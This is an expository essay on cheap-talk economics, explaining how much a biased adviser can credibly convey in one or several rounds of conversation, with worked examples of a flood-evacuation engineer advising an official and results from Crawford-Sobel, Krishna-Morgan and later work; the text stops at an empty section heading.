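# Multi-round strategic conversation under decision deadlines

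## What a single message from a biased adviser can reveal

Many decisions depend on advice from someone who knows more than the decision-maker and wants a somewhat different outcome, such as a general advising a minister or a broker advising an investor. Economists study such advice as *cheap talk*, meaning messages that cost nothing to send, bind nobody and can't be checked by the listener. They mainly ask how much a listener can learn from words alone when the speaker has a reason to slant them.

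Suppose a county official has until six in the evening to decide how much of a river valley to evacuate. An engineer has read the upstream gauges, but the official has not. Both want a larger evacuation for a larger flood. But the engineer will be blamed if anyone drowns and will pay none of the cost of moving people, so the engineer always wants to evacuate a little more of the valley than the official does. The engineer phones in one assessment. The official can act on it or keep the engineer on the line while the buses wait. Whether another exchange is worth the time depends first on how much the single assessment conveyed.

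### The model

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, built the model from which most later work on the subject starts. Its simplest version has one unknown quantity, the *state* θ, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. In the valley, θ is the share that the official would evacuate if the official knew what the engineer knows. The *adviser* (the engineer) learns θ and sends one message. The *decision maker* (the official) hears the message and takes an action a, also a number.

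The decision maker wants the action a to match the state θ and has the payoff −(a − θ)². The adviser has the payoff −(a − θ − b)², which is highest when the action is θ + b. The *bias* b is how far the adviser's preferred action lies above the decision maker's. It is the same in every state, and both parties know it. The decision maker's *loss* is the expected squared distance between the action and the true state, so an error of 0.2 adds four times as much loss as an error of 0.1.

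The adviser cannot make a binding promise to be candid, and the decision maker cannot make one to follow the advice. (Letting the adviser decide, which economists call delegation, is a different problem, discussed later.) We therefore look for an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither party can gain by changing only their own. The adviser sends whichever message leads to the action closest to θ + b. The decision maker works out which states would have produced that message and, since losses are squared, chooses their average as the action.

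The decision maker's expected loss is then the variance of the state that remains after the message. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, point out that the adviser's expected loss is that same variance plus b². Whatever lowers one party's expected loss therefore lowers the other's by the same amount. Before the adviser learns the state, both prefer the equilibrium that leaves the least variance, even though they disagree about which action is best.

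There is always a *babbling* equilibrium, in which the adviser's messages carry no information and help neither party. If the decision maker ignores every message, the adviser can do no better than to send the same message in every state, and if the adviser does that, the decision maker is right to ignore it. The decision maker takes the action 1/2 regardless, and the expected loss is the variance of a state distributed uniformly over [0, 1], which is 1/12, or about 0.0833.

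### Why exact reports fail

At the other extreme, the engineer would report θ truthfully. Suppose the bias is 1/12 and the official believes every report. When θ is 0.40, the engineer wants about 0.48 of the valley cleared and can get it by reporting 0.48. The official knows the bias and could subtract 1/12 from each report, but then the engineer gains by adding 2/12. No fixed discount helps, because the engineer does better by adding 1/12 more than the official subtracts.

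In a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, the teacher illustrates this with a political example. An adviser who favours intervention exaggerates the seriousness of a conflict instead of stating that preference to the president, so the president cannot tell an honest warning from an exaggerated one.

The argument works only if the adviser can exaggerate slightly. *Lecture 4*, a set of graduate course slides by Wolitzky (2024), uses an example with four possible states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias of 3/16. An adviser who sees 0 and claims 1/4 ends up 1/16 away from the preferred action instead of 3/16, so exact reports fail here too. With a bias below 1/8, though, the smallest available lie would land further from the preferred action than the truth, so the adviser does better by telling the truth. When the state is continuous, the adviser can always exaggerate by just the right amount, so even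 a small bias is enough to make exact reports fail.

### Why the adviser can still report a range

Vaguer messages work better. If the engineer can say only "low" or "high", the obvious dividing line is 1/2, and the official answers "low" with the action 1/4 and "high" with 3/4. But this line fails, because an engineer who sees θ = 0.45 wants 0.53, which is closer to 3/4 than to 1/4, and so says "high" although the state is in the lower half.

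It holds if it moves down far enough. Call the cut c. The official now answers "low" with c/2 and "high" with (1 + c)/2. An engineer who sees exactly c must find the two actions equally good, since otherwise engineers just to one side of the cut would switch messages. The preferred action at the cut, c + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two answers:

c + b = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = 1/2 − 2b.

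The engineer now reports honestly because the high interval is longer than the low one. Saying "high" still raises the action, but to the middle of a wide range, which is too high for an engineer just below the cut.

The same reasoning covers any number of intervals. Let the cuts be θ₁, θ₂ and so on, with θ₀ = 0 at the bottom and 1 at the top. The decision maker answers each message with the midpoint of its interval, and at each cut the adviser must be indifferent between the two neighbouring midpoints:

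θₙ + b = ½ [(θₙ₋₁ + θₙ)/2 + (θₙ + θₙ₊₁)/2].

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives

θₙ₊₁ − θₙ = (θₙ − θₙ₋₁) + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, so advice is most precise at the end of the scale opposite the adviser's bias. An engineer who wants big evacuations can be fairly precise about small floods but only vague about large ones.

Crawford and Sobel proved that no code can do better than intervals, and the proof is short in the uniform case. For any two actions that the adviser's messages bring about in equilibrium, the adviser prefers whichever is nearer to θ + b. The two actions therefore tie at a single state, with the lower action preferred below it and the higher one above, which sorts the states into intervals. The lower action is an average of states below the tie, so it cannot exceed the tie, and it follows that the two actions must be at least 2b apart.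 Only finitely many such actions fit between 0 and 1, so the number of intervals is finite too. The original existence proof contained some incorrect statements, which Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, but the theorem still holds.

### A worked case: b = 1/12

With a bias of b = 1/12, the cut lies at 1/2 − 2/12 = 1/3. The adviser says "low" when the state is below 1/3, which brings the action 1/6, and "high" when it is above 1/3, which brings the action 2/3. At the cut, the adviser's preferred action is 1/3 + 1/12 = 5/12, midway between the two actions. The interval lengths, 1/3 and 2/3, differ by the required 4b = 1/3.

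For the loss, note that a state somewhere in an interval of length L has variance L²/12, and that the state falls in that interval with probability L. Each interval therefore contributes L³/12:

(1/27 + 8/27)/12 = 1/36 = 0.0278.

With babbling, where the message carries no information, the loss is 1/12 (about 0.0833), which equals the bias only by coincidence. So one coarse message removes two thirds of the loss, even though the decision maker has good reason to distrust the adviser.

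An official who hears the reassuring message, "low", still faces an expected loss of 1/108 (about 0.009), while one who hears the alarming message, "high", faces 1/27 (about 0.037), four times as much. The official therefore has a much stronger reason to ask again after "high".

Three intervals would be better still, but this bias is slightly too large to allow them. If the lowest interval had almost no length, the next two would be 4b and 8b long, and together they must come to less than 1. In general, N intervals need b below 1/(2N(N − 1)), which is 1/4 for two intervals, 1/12 for three and 1/24 for four. The table applies the same arithmetic to other biases. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) work through the case b = 1/10 and get 37/1200, the figure in the third row.

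| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Cuts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 3 | 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.0159 |
| 1/12 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.0278 |
| 1/10 | 2 | 0.300 | 0.0308 |
| 1/5 | 2 | 0.100 | 0.0608 |
| 1/4 or more | 1 | none | 0.0833 |

These figures assume that the parties settle on the most informative equilibrium, but the definition of equilibrium doesn't require this. At b = 1/12, babbling is also an equilibrium. The usual defence of the informative equilibrium is that both parties expect to do better in it, with the adviser's expected loss falling from 0.090 to 0.035. That loss is an average over states, and in some states the adviser would prefer babbling. For example, an adviser who sees 5/12 wants the action 1/2, which is the action taken under babbling.

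Wolitzky describes a further argument, due to Chen, Kartik and Sobel. Everyone expects an adviser with an upward bias to exaggerate, so the adviser should be believed when reporting the lowest possible state, 0. An equilibrium is therefore suspect if an adviser who sees 0 would gain by revealing it. When b = 1/12, that adviser wants the action 1/12. The babbling equilibrium fails the test because it leads to the action 1/2, while revealing the state would lead to 0, which is much closer to 1/12. The two-interval equilibrium narrowly passes because it leads to 1/6, which is exactly as far from 1/12 as 0 is. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how people are likely to interpret such a report, and two strangers may still misunderstand each other.

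### Where a single message stops working

As the bias grows, the cut at 1/2 − 2b moves towards zero, and at b = 1/4 the low interval disappears. If b = 0.3 and the official were ready to believe a message meaning "almost no flood", the official would respond to it with an action near 0 and to any other message with an action near 1/2. Even an engineer who sees θ = 0 wants 0.3, which is closer to 1/2 than to 0, so no engineer would send the low message. Equilibria with more than two intervals need an even smaller bias, so when b is 1/4 or more, a single message can support only babbling.

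At b = 0.3, the engineer cannot credibly convey any information in one message, even though both parties want more evacuation for a worse flood. If the engineer could be held to exact reports, each party would expect to do better than under babbling by 0.0833. The limit of 1/4 applies only to a single message, however. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) note in *Straight Talk* that a suitable two-round conversation can carry information up to a bias of 1/√8, about 0.354.

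The numbers are also specific to this version of the model. Sobel and Crawford obtained intervals for a much wider class of preferences, but the constant step of 4b and the limit at 1/4 come from squared losses and a uniformly distributed state. The model also assumes a single dimension of disagreement and a bias that both sides know, though a real adviser's bias is seldom public.

### Three kinds of time pressure

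"Short of time" can describe quite different situations, and they bear on a second message in different ways.

A *hard deadline* is a moment, known to both parties, after which no message can affect the decision. If the buses must leave at six, the official and the engineer both know which call is the last, and the engineer can plan what to say accordingly.

With a *random deadline*, the parties know how likely an interruption is but not when it will come, just as the storm may bring down the phone line at any minute. The *stopping probability*, λ, is the chance that the conversation ends before the next message. An engineer who holds something back for a later call may never get to make it.

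A *delay cost* is what a party loses for each round that talking postpones the decision. Here the line stays up and there is no deadline, but the water rises while the two talk. Sending a message adds no loss beyond the time it takes. In the worked case, even perfect information could save the official no more than the remaining loss, which is 0.037 after "high" and 0.009 after "low". If the delay cost of one more round is greater than that, in the same units, the official should stop listening and send the buses.

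*Cheap Talk* (Krishna and Morgan, 2018) lists more extensive communication among the remedies for biased advice, but adding a round is not enough by itself to deliver any of that saving. If the official only listens while the engineer speaks a second time, nothing is gained in this model. The engineer knew the state from the start and can foresee the action that each pair of messages will bring, so choosing among pairs is no different from choosing among single messages. The second message can add something only if an event between the two messages is one the engineer cannot foresee when choosing the first. In the two-round equilibrium, that event is a random draw that the two parties make together.

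## How a second round makes the adviser say more

Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *The art of conversation*, proposed a conversation with two steps, a face-to-face meeting and then a written report from the adviser. At the meeting, the adviser gives a partial account of the state, and both parties simultaneously take part in a random draw. Valsecchi (2008), in *Learning from Experts*, describes the two sides as deeming the meeting a success or a failure based on the draw. If the meeting is a success, the adviser sends a further message and the decision maker acts on it; otherwise, the decision maker acts on the first account alone.

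The draw carries no news about the flood. It supplies the event that the engineer cannot foresee when choosing the first message.

### A draw that neither party can bias

An ordinary coin would work if both parties could see it land. If only one can see it, that person has a motive to lie about the result. The official always expects to do better with more information, so would report every toss as a success. The engineer would report whichever result led to the larger evacuation, or to the one closest to what the engineer wants.

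They can instead simulate a coin flip by talking. Each picks 1 or 2 at random, with equal chances, and they say their numbers at the same time.

| | Official says 1 | Official says 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Engineer says 1** | talk goes on | talk ends |
| **Engineer says 2** | talk ends | talk goes on |

If the engineer wants the talk to go on and says 1 every time, the official still says 1 half the time, so the talk goes on with probability 1/2. Saying 2 every time, or any mixture of 1 and 2, gives the same odds. The official can't shift the odds alone either, so neither gains by departing from a random pick. Game theorists call this procedure a *jointly controlled lottery*. Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, traces it to a 1968 report by Aumann, Maschler and Stearns, one of a series that the US Disarmament Agency commissioned.

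The engineer and the official must speak at the same time. If the engineer heard the official's number first, the engineer could choose the outcome. So they can't use an ordinary exchange of e-mails, but they could write sealed notes and open them together.

The parties can produce other odds by choosing from more numbers. In Wolitzky's version, each party names a whole number from 0 to 99, then they add the two numbers and keep the last two digits of the sum. As long as one of them picks at random, all hundred results are equally likely, whatever the other picks. To end the talk with probability 0.24, the parties agree beforehand that any result from 0 to 23 ends it.

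When the lottery comes out against further talk, the parties can still communicate, but they treat whatever follows as babbling. Chen and colleagues point out that babbling can follow any history of messages and still be an equilibrium. This is a weak spot in practice, because the official would like to hear more after a failed meeting, and if the engineer expected the official to give in and listen, failure would be no threat. The construction therefore relies on both people keeping to a convention that at least one of them will sometimes regret. An interruption from outside would end the talk without relying on that convention.

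### Low bias: the monotonic equilibrium

Krishna and Morgan found two equilibria of this kind. In the *monotonic* one, which suits a low bias, each message still covers one unbroken stretch of the scale, and higher stretches lead to higher actions on average.

With the same bias of 1/12, a single message could only reveal whether the state was below or above 1/3. Now the engineer first tells the official whether the state is below or above 1/6. If it is below, the official takes the action 1/12 and the conversation ends. If it is above, the lottery determines whether the conversation continues. With probability λ it ends, and the official, knowing only that the state lies between 1/6 and 1, takes the action 7/12. Otherwise the engineer says whether the state is below or above 5/12, and the official takes the action 7/24 or 17/24, respectively.

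The second message is honest for the same reason as in the one-message case. At 5/12 the engineer wants 1/2, which is midway between 7/24 and 17/24.

The first message is harder to keep truthful. Suppose there were no lottery and the conversation always continued. An engineer who sees a state of 1/6 wants the action 1/4. Saying "low" would lead to 1/12, while saying "high" and then "but not very high" would lead to 7/24, which is much closer to 1/4. This engineer would therefore say "high", as would many engineers who see smaller floods, and the first message would lose its meaning.

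The lottery makes that exaggeration dangerous. The engineer who says "high" may never get to add "but not very high", and the official will then clear 7/12 of the valley. For the cut at 1/6 to hold, the sure result of "low" and the gamble of "high" must leave the engineer there equally far from the preferred action, in expected squared distance:

(1/12 − 1/4)² = λ(7/12 − 1/4)² + (1 − λ)(7/24 − 1/4)²

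1/36 = λ/9 + (1 − λ)/576, which gives λ = 5/21, or about 0.24.

So the talk has to end early a little less than one time in four.

The engineer's dislike of risk is a large part of the explanation. The gamble leads on average to the action 0.36, which is closer to the engineer's preferred 0.25 than the sure action of 0.083. The engineer would take the gamble if only the average mattered, but squared losses also penalize the spread between 7/24 and 7/12, which accounts for more than half of the gamble's expected loss at the cut (0.0154 out of 0.0278). Valsecchi makes the general point that chance breaks the fixed link between the adviser's message and the action, and that the more risk-averse the adviser is, the more this weakens the motive to withhold information.

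The official's loss is the sum of three parts, for a low state, a high state with the talk cut short, and a high state with a second message:

0.0004 + (5/21)(0.0482) + (16/21)(0.0178) = 0.0255.

One message leaves a loss of 0.0278, and the second round removes one twelfth of that. In this equilibrium, the engineer sends a second message in about 63% of cases, because the state is above 1/6 five times in six and the talk then continues 16 times in 21.

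The lottery doesn't need exactly these odds. With a fair lottery, the first cut moves up to about 0.25 and the loss is 0.0260, which is still lower than with a single message. But the equilibrium requires both parties to know the odds, because the engineer has to weigh them.

The odds of 5/21 are the best for this bias. Goltsman and colleagues show that no conversation, however long, can bring the loss below b(1 − b)/3, and that a conversation reaches this limit only if an adviser who sees the state 0 is certain to get the action b, which is what that adviser wants. Here the lowest interval runs from 0 to 1/6, so its midpoint is 1/12, which equals b, and the loss of 0.0255 equals the limit.

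The same test shows that the method works only when b is at most 1/8. The lowest state gets the action b only if the first cut lies at 2b. The engineer at that cut wants 3b, but "low" leads to b, which misses by 2b. If the talk ends after "high", the action is (1 + 2b)/2, which misses by 1/2 − 2b. An interruption can deter the engineer only if it is at least as bad as an honest "low", so 1/2 − 2b must be at least 2b, which means b can be no more than 1/8. Wolitzky notes that monotonic equilibria still exist above 1/8 but do worse than the best single message.

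The gain also varies with the bias. Wolitzky's example has a bias of 1/10, with cuts at 1/5 and 2/5 and a probability of 5/9 that the talk goes on. The loss there falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300, less than 3%. At a bias of 1/20 it falls by less than 1%. The gain is unusually large at a bias of 1/12, because a single message does unusually badly when the bias is just large enough to rule out a third interval. At 1/8 there is no gain, since the best single message already has its cut at 1/4 and gives the lowest state the action 1/8. Exceptions like this are why Krishna and Morgan's abstract uses the phrase "(almost) all cases" when describing the improvement.

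### High bias: putting both ends of the scale together

For a higher bias, Krishna and Morgan use a *non-monotonic* equilibrium. The adviser's first message distinguishes the middle of the scale from the two ends, but not the ends from each other. This equilibrium beats the best single message for biases between 1/8 and 1/√8 (about 0.354).

*Dynamic Strategic Information Transmission* (Golosov, Skreta and colleagues, 2013) works through an example with a bias of 0.256, just above the limit of 1/4 for a single message. The adviser is a piano teacher. A parent wants to spend an amount on lessons that matches the child's talent, and the teacher always wants the parent to spend more. The teacher first tells the parents of average children that their child is average, and tells the parents of both the most and the least gifted children that they "have an interesting child". Those parents find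 out only later whether the teacher meant very gifted or not gifted.

In the valley, with this larger bias, the exchange goes as follows.

1. The engineer sees the state. If it lies between 0.058 and 0.982, the engineer says "middle". The official takes the action 0.520, the midpoint of that range, and the talk ends.
2. If the state is below 0.058 or above 0.982, the engineer says "extreme", without saying which end.
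3. A fair lottery decides whether the talk goes on. If it ends, the official takes the average of all the extreme states, 0.253. The average is this low because the bottom group is more than three times as wide as the top one.
4. If the talk goes on, the engineer says "very low" or "very high", and the official takes the action 0.029 or 0.991.

| State | First message | Action if talk ends | Action if talk goes on |
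|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.058 | "extreme" | 0.253 | 0.029 |
| 0.058 to 0.982 | "middle" | 0.520 | no further talk |
| above 0.982 | "extreme" | 0.253 | 0.991 |

The official knows that the flood calls for clearing either almost nobody, with a 77% chance, or almost everybody, with a 23% chance. With squared losses, the best response is the action 0.253, which clears about a quarter of the valley. This looks absurd because the official knows that neither case calls for clearing a quarter. A real official might well refuse to act on such a message, and a different loss function could lead to a different choice.

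### Two decisions or one decision with a coin

The piano example has no lottery in it. The parent makes two spending decisions, one after each message, and the two count equally. The teacher's total payoff after actions a₁ and a₂ is

−(a₁ − θ − b)² − (a₂ − θ − b)².

Now suppose that there is only one decision, and that a fair lottery determines whether the decision maker takes it after the first message or after the second. The adviser's expected payoff is

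−½(a₁ − θ − b)² − ½(a₂ − θ − b)².

This is half of the first expression for every state and every pair of actions, so the adviser ranks pairs of messages the same way in both settings. Golosov and colleagues note the same equivalence, for the adviser, between a sequence of actions and a lottery over them.

The decision maker's side carries over as well. After "extreme" the parent knows just what the official knows if the talk ends there, and both take the average of the states that remain possible. After the second message, again, both know the same. The cuts and actions are therefore identical, and the payoffs for the single decision are half of those for the two. (With several decisions an adviser can also make later advice depend on whether the decision maker followed the earlier advice, which is how Golosov and colleagues get full revelation in other cases. The piano teacher doesn't do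 this.)

### Checking the two cuts

Call the lower cut x and the upper cut z. Write m for the action after "middle" and p for the action after "extreme" when the talk ends. An engineer exactly at either cut must find the two first messages equally good:

at x: (m − x − b)² = ½(p − x − b)² + ½(x/2 − x − b)²

at z: (m − z − b)² = ½(p − z − b)² + ½((1 + z)/2 − z − b)²

At the lower cut the engineer sees 0.058 and wants 0.314. Saying "middle" gives a squared miss of (0.520 − 0.314)² = 0.0424. Saying "extreme", and then "very low" if the talk goes on, gives

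½(0.253 − 0.314)² + ½(0.029 − 0.314)² = ½(0.0037) + ½(0.0812) = 0.0425.

At the upper cut the engineer sees 0.982 and wants 1.238, which is more than the whole valley. "Middle" gives (0.520 − 1.238)² = 0.516. "Extreme", followed if possible by "very high", gives

½(0.253 − 1.238)² + ½(0.991 − 1.238)² = ½(0.970) + ½(0.061) = 0.516.

Both conditions hold, apart from rounding in the third figure, and they are enough to determine which option engineers choose in every other state. With squared losses, the advantage of one option over another changes linearly with the state, and a higher state always favours the option with the higher average action. The averages are 0.141 for "extreme, very low", 0.520 for "middle" and 0.622 for "extreme, very high". As the state rises, engineers therefore switch from "extreme, very low" to "middle" at the first cut and from "middle" to "extreme, very high" at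 the second.

The engineer must also prefer to be honest in the second message, and this condition holds easily. An engineer at the lower cut wants 0.314, which is 0.285 away from "very low" but 0.677 away from "very high", so lying would overshoot badly. Engineers are honest at this stage because the two groups are so far apart. Golosov and colleagues credit Krishna and Morgan with the idea of grouping states that lie so far apart that the adviser will later be willing to separate them.

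### What keeps the first message honest

An engineer who sees a state of 0.8 wants 1.056, but an honest "middle" brings 0.520. If the conversation always continued, this engineer would say "extreme" and then "very high", get 0.991, and be almost satisfied. Every other engineer in the upper half of the scale would do the same, so "very high" would no longer mean much.

With the lottery, the same lie results in 0.253 half the time, which is far worse than 0.520 for an engineer who wants as large an evacuation as possible. The expected squared miss is 0.287 after "middle" and 0.325 after the lie, so the engineer tells the truth. The risk that the talk will end too soon keeps the first message honest. Only engineers above 0.982 stand to gain enough from "very high" to accept that risk.

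At the bottom of the scale, the engineer's hopes are reversed. An engineer who sees a state of 0 wants the action 0.256. With a single message, this engineer could not credibly report a tiny flood. If the engineer says "extreme" and the talk then ends, the official takes the action 0.253, almost exactly what this engineer wants. The engineer accepts the risk of having to say "very low" if the talk continues in return for the chance that it ends.

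So the lottery has to give both groups a reason to say "extreme". If the talk always ended after the first message, the engineers at the top would have no reason to say it, since 0.520 suits them better than 0.253. If the talk always continued, the engineers at the lower cut would stop saying it too, because 0.520 is closer to what they want than 0.029.

### How much the second round is worth here

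The loss is 0.0833 under babbling and 0.0721 in this equilibrium, a reduction of 13.5%. These figures match half the two-decision payoffs that Golosov and colleagues report for the parent, which are −0.167 under babbling and −0.144 with the better communication. The engineer's expected loss falls from 0.149 to 0.138.

The engineer sends a second message only about 4% of the time, because the two extreme groups together make up 7.6% of the scale and the lottery lets the engineer go on in half of those cases. In more than nine conversations out of ten, the official hears "middle", clears 52% of the valley instead of 50%, and learns very little.

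Almost all of the benefit comes from the extreme states, where clearing half of the valley would be a bad mistake. If the engineer could be trusted to send the first message honestly, it alone would reduce the loss to 0.0784. The rare second message accounts for the rest of the reduction, more than half of the total. It also supports the first message, because the engineers at the top would not say "extreme" without the prospect of a second message.

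The example uses a fair lottery because the parent's two decisions count equally, but a different lottery would give a lower loss for this bias. Chen and colleagues explain that there are only two indifference conditions for three quantities (the two cuts and the stopping probability), so there is a range of solutions, one of which gives the lowest loss. With a stopping probability slightly below 0.6, the loss is about 0.071, so the fair lottery is only slightly worse.

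Chen and colleagues construct another two-round conversation, for a bias of 0.2, in which the engineer's first message puts the states into two groups that alternate along the scale, and each group then has its own lottery. For biases between 1/8 and 1/√8, they conjecture that no such scheme beats Krishna and Morgan's non-monotonic equilibrium.

### Why it stops at 1/√8

A more biased engineer has more to gain by claiming "very high", so the threat of an early end has to grow with the bias. Meanwhile the two extreme groups shrink. Chen and colleagues find the limit by letting them shrink to almost nothing, with x close to 0 and z close to 1. The action after "middle" is then 1/2. The action after "extreme" when the talk ends, which they call α, can still take different values, because it depends on the relative size of the two tiny groups. The indifference conditions become

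(1/2 − b)² = λ(α − b)² + (1 − λ)b²

(1/2 + b)² = λ(1 + b − α)² + (1 − λ)b²

and their solution is

λ = 4b²/(1 − 4b²) and α = 1/2 − 1/(4b) + 2b.

At a bias of 0.3, the talk must end with probability 0.56, and α is 0.27. At a bias of 1/√8, the required probability reaches 1 and α reaches 1/2. The engineer would then never get to send the second message, and the official would take the same action after "extreme" as after "middle", so the conversation would be no better than babbling. For any larger bias, the required probability would exceed 1, so no lottery would work.

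This limit applies to conversations of Krishna and Morgan's type and to the longer ones that Chen and colleagues build from them, so it doesn't rule out other kinds of informative conversation at higher biases. Goltsman and colleagues showed that talk is useless once the bias exceeds 1/2. For biases between 0.354 and 1/2, nobody had found an informative conversation or proved that none exists when Wolitzky taught the subject in 2024.

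## What third, later and unlimited rounds add

When the bias is 1/4, a single message is useless, but a second round with the best choice of lottery reduces the official's loss from 0.0833 to 0.0697. The value of a third or later round depends on how much further the loss could fall while the official remains free to choose the action.

### The lowest loss that talk can reach

Goltsman and colleagues find this limit by adding a *mediator*, a neutral third party who hears the engineer in private and then recommends an action to the official, possibly after a random draw. The official may ignore the recommendation. The best mediator does at least as well as any conversation, because a mediator could ask the engineer for the state, simulate the conversation, and recommend the action it leads to.

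Their proof leads to a formula that holds for every equilibrium, with or without a mediator. Write m₀ for the expected squared distance between the action and what the engineer wants when the state is 0. Then

loss = [b(1 − b) + m₀]/3.

To see why, let L be the loss. The official always takes the average of the states that remain possible, so the variance of the action and its covariance with the state both equal 1/12 − L. Let M(θ) be the engineer's expected squared miss in state θ, and let m₀ be its value in state 0. If the engineer can't gain by misreporting in any state, M must change with the state at the rate −2(ā(θ) − θ − b), where ā(θ) is the average action in state θ. At any other rate, the engineer in some states would gain by acting as if the state were slightly different. Adding up these changes from state 0 and averaging over all states gives an average miss of m₀ + b − 2L. The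 average miss also equals L + b², so 3L = b − b² + m₀.

Since m₀ can't be negative, the loss can't be lower than b(1 − b)/3. One conversation is better than another exactly when its m₀ is smaller, meaning that the engineer who sees no flood at all does better. For a single message at b = 1/12, that engineer wants 1/12 and gets 1/6, so m₀ is (1/12)² = 1/144 and the formula gives the familiar loss of 1/36.

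At a bias of 1/4, the best mediator needs only two recommendations. Suppose the engineer tells a neutral dispatcher whether the state is below or above 1/6. If it is below, the dispatcher recommends clearing 1/4 of the valley. If it is above, the dispatcher recommends clearing 7/12 with probability 9/10 and 1/4 with probability 1/10.

The scheme works because the dispatcher passes on one "high" report in ten as "low". If the dispatcher passed on every report unchanged, the official would answer "low" with 1/12. An engineer at the cut wants 5/12, which is closer to 7/12, so they would say "high". With the false lows mixed in, a third of the recommendations to clear 1/4 come from high states. The average state behind those recommendations is then exactly 1/4, so the official is willing to follow them. Both recommendations are now 1/6 away from what the engineer at the cut wants, so that engineer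 has no reason to lie. The engineer who sees state 0 always gets 1/4, so m₀ is zero and the loss is 0.0625.

The engineer and the official can't copy this by talking, because the official must not know which low recommendations are genuine, and in a conversation the official hears everything the engineer says and sees the result of every lottery. Working backwards from the last message, Goltsman and colleagues show that if a conversation with a fixed number of rounds always ends in action b at state 0, it also always ends in b at every state up to 2b and never does at higher states. The monotonic equilibrium has the same structure, and it works only up to a bias of 1/8. So for any bias between 1/8 and 1/2, no fixed number of rounds matches the mediator. They expect the same of talk with no fixed limit, but they have no proof.

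| Bias b | Best single message | Best known two-round talk | Best mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 0.0278 | 0.0255 | 0.0255 |
| 1/8 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| 1/5 | 0.0608 | 0.0569 | 0.0533 |
| 1/4 | 0.0833 | 0.0697 | 0.0625 |
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0792 | 0.0700 |
| 0.4 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 |

When the bias is at most 1/8, two rounds do as well as the mediator, so a third can add nothing. At biases of 1/8, 1/18, 1/32 and so on, even the second round adds nothing. At a bias of 1/4, two rounds fall 0.0072 short of the mediator, a gap that longer talk might close.

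The parties can do without the mediator if each privately observes a signal before they talk. The two signals must be correlated with each other but unrelated to the state. Forges proved in 1985, for games with finitely many states and actions, that a single message can then achieve whatever a mediator can. Blume extended this to the best mediator for the valley's model in 2012. On this account, the parties lack correlated private randomness, and more rounds of open talk don't supply it.

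### A third round at a bias of 1/4

Chen and colleagues study a family of long conversations they call *straight talk*. In each round the engineer sends one of two messages, and at most one of them lets the talk continue. After that message comes a lottery with two possible results, one of which ends the talk. The conversation can therefore continue along only one path. Both of Krishna and Morgan's equilibria are straight talk.

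The example for three rounds has a bias of 1/4 and runs as follows.

1. If the state lies between 0.078 and 0.97, the engineer says "middle". The official takes the action 0.524 and the talk ends.
2. Otherwise the engineer says "extreme". With probability 0.54 the first lottery ends the talk, and the official takes the average of the extreme states, 0.302.
3. If the talk goes on, an engineer who sees a state between 0.97 and 0.99 says so and gets the action 0.98. The others say "not that".
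4. With probability 0.006 a second lottery ends the talk, and the official takes the action 0.148.
5. If the talk survives that too, the engineer says "very low" or "very high" and gets 0.039 or 0.995.

The only new step separates the states just above 0.97 from those just above 0.99. An engineer at 0.99 wants the action 1.24. Speaking up in the second round gets this engineer 0.98. Waiting would bring 0.995, but with a small chance of ending up at 0.148, which is much worse. Since there is so little to gain, a risk of less than 1% makes the engineer indifferent between speaking and waiting. Engineers with higher states have more to gain from a higher action, so they wait.

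The official hardly cares whether the state is 0.98 or 0.995. According to the formula, the third round can help only by making the engineer who sees state 0 better off. When the conversation continues, that engineer wants 0.25 but has to say "very low" and gets about 0.04. This gap accounts for most of m₀.

Chen and colleagues explain how a change at the top of the scale affects the bottom. With the new cut, an engineer at 0.97 who says "extreme" can hope for only 0.98 instead of 0.985. Some engineers near that cut therefore switch to "middle", which raises the action after "middle". An engineer near the lower cut already finds that action too high, so more low engineers now say "extreme". This widens the lowest group and raises its midpoint, so the engineer at state 0 gets an action slightly closer to 0.25. Chen and colleagues call this intuition incomplete because the probabilities of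 the lotteries must also change.

### Why later rounds gain so little

The same trick can be repeated to add more rounds. Chen and colleagues show that, for every bias between 1/8 and 1/√8, straight talk can last any number of rounds from two up. They also state a theorem that the best conversation with one more round always beats the best shorter one. In their eleven-round example, the extra cuts spread fairly evenly over the short stretch at the top.

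With unlimited rounds, the conversation turns into a waiting game. After the first lottery, the official in effect counts slowly up from 0.97 to 1, and an engineer with a high state stops the count when it reaches the true state. At every moment there is a small risk that the talk will end first. By waiting a moment longer, an engineer at z can raise the action by a small amount ε, which lowers the squared miss by about 2bε. If the talk ends in that moment, the official takes y, the average of the states that remain. The two balance if the risk of interruption per unit of the count is

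2b / [(z + b − y)² − b²].

With a lowest group like the one in the example, this rate is about 0.64 at 0.97 and 0.36 at the top. The stretch is only 0.03 long, so all the later lotteries together end less than 2% of the conversations that get that far, while the first lottery ends more than half. Engineers in the lowest group never stop the count, so they are known to be low once it is over.

In the three-round example, the engineer reaches the third message in about 4% of conversations. If every engineer who saw a state above 0.97 could report it exactly, the direct gain would be less than 0.000003, because the official already knows those states to within 0.03. Any further gain has to come from the small shifts in the first two cuts.

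Chen and colleagues plot the gains from a third round and from unlimited rounds against the bias, on a graph whose scale ends at 0.00003. At a bias of 1/4, a third round lowers the loss by about 0.00002. The second round lowers it by 0.0136 at the same bias, and by 0.0112 in the piano teacher's example. The second round is therefore worth several hundred times as much as all later rounds together. Even unlimited straight talk closes less than half a per cent of the gap between two rounds and the mediator.

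These results come from a November 2017 draft, and some are less secure than its introduction suggests. Chen and colleagues prove that each added round helps, but they compare only conversations in which all the later cuts lie at the top of the scale. They conjecture that these conversations are the best ones. They also conjecture that Krishna and Morgan's two-round equilibrium is the best of its length, though the introduction presents this as a result. The limit of 0.00003 applies only to straight talk. In other conversations, both of the engineer's messages can lead to more talk. Chen and colleagues don't know whether these conversations do better than straight talk when there are more than two rounds, so some long conversation may still close more of the gap.

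### Revealing steps and lottery steps

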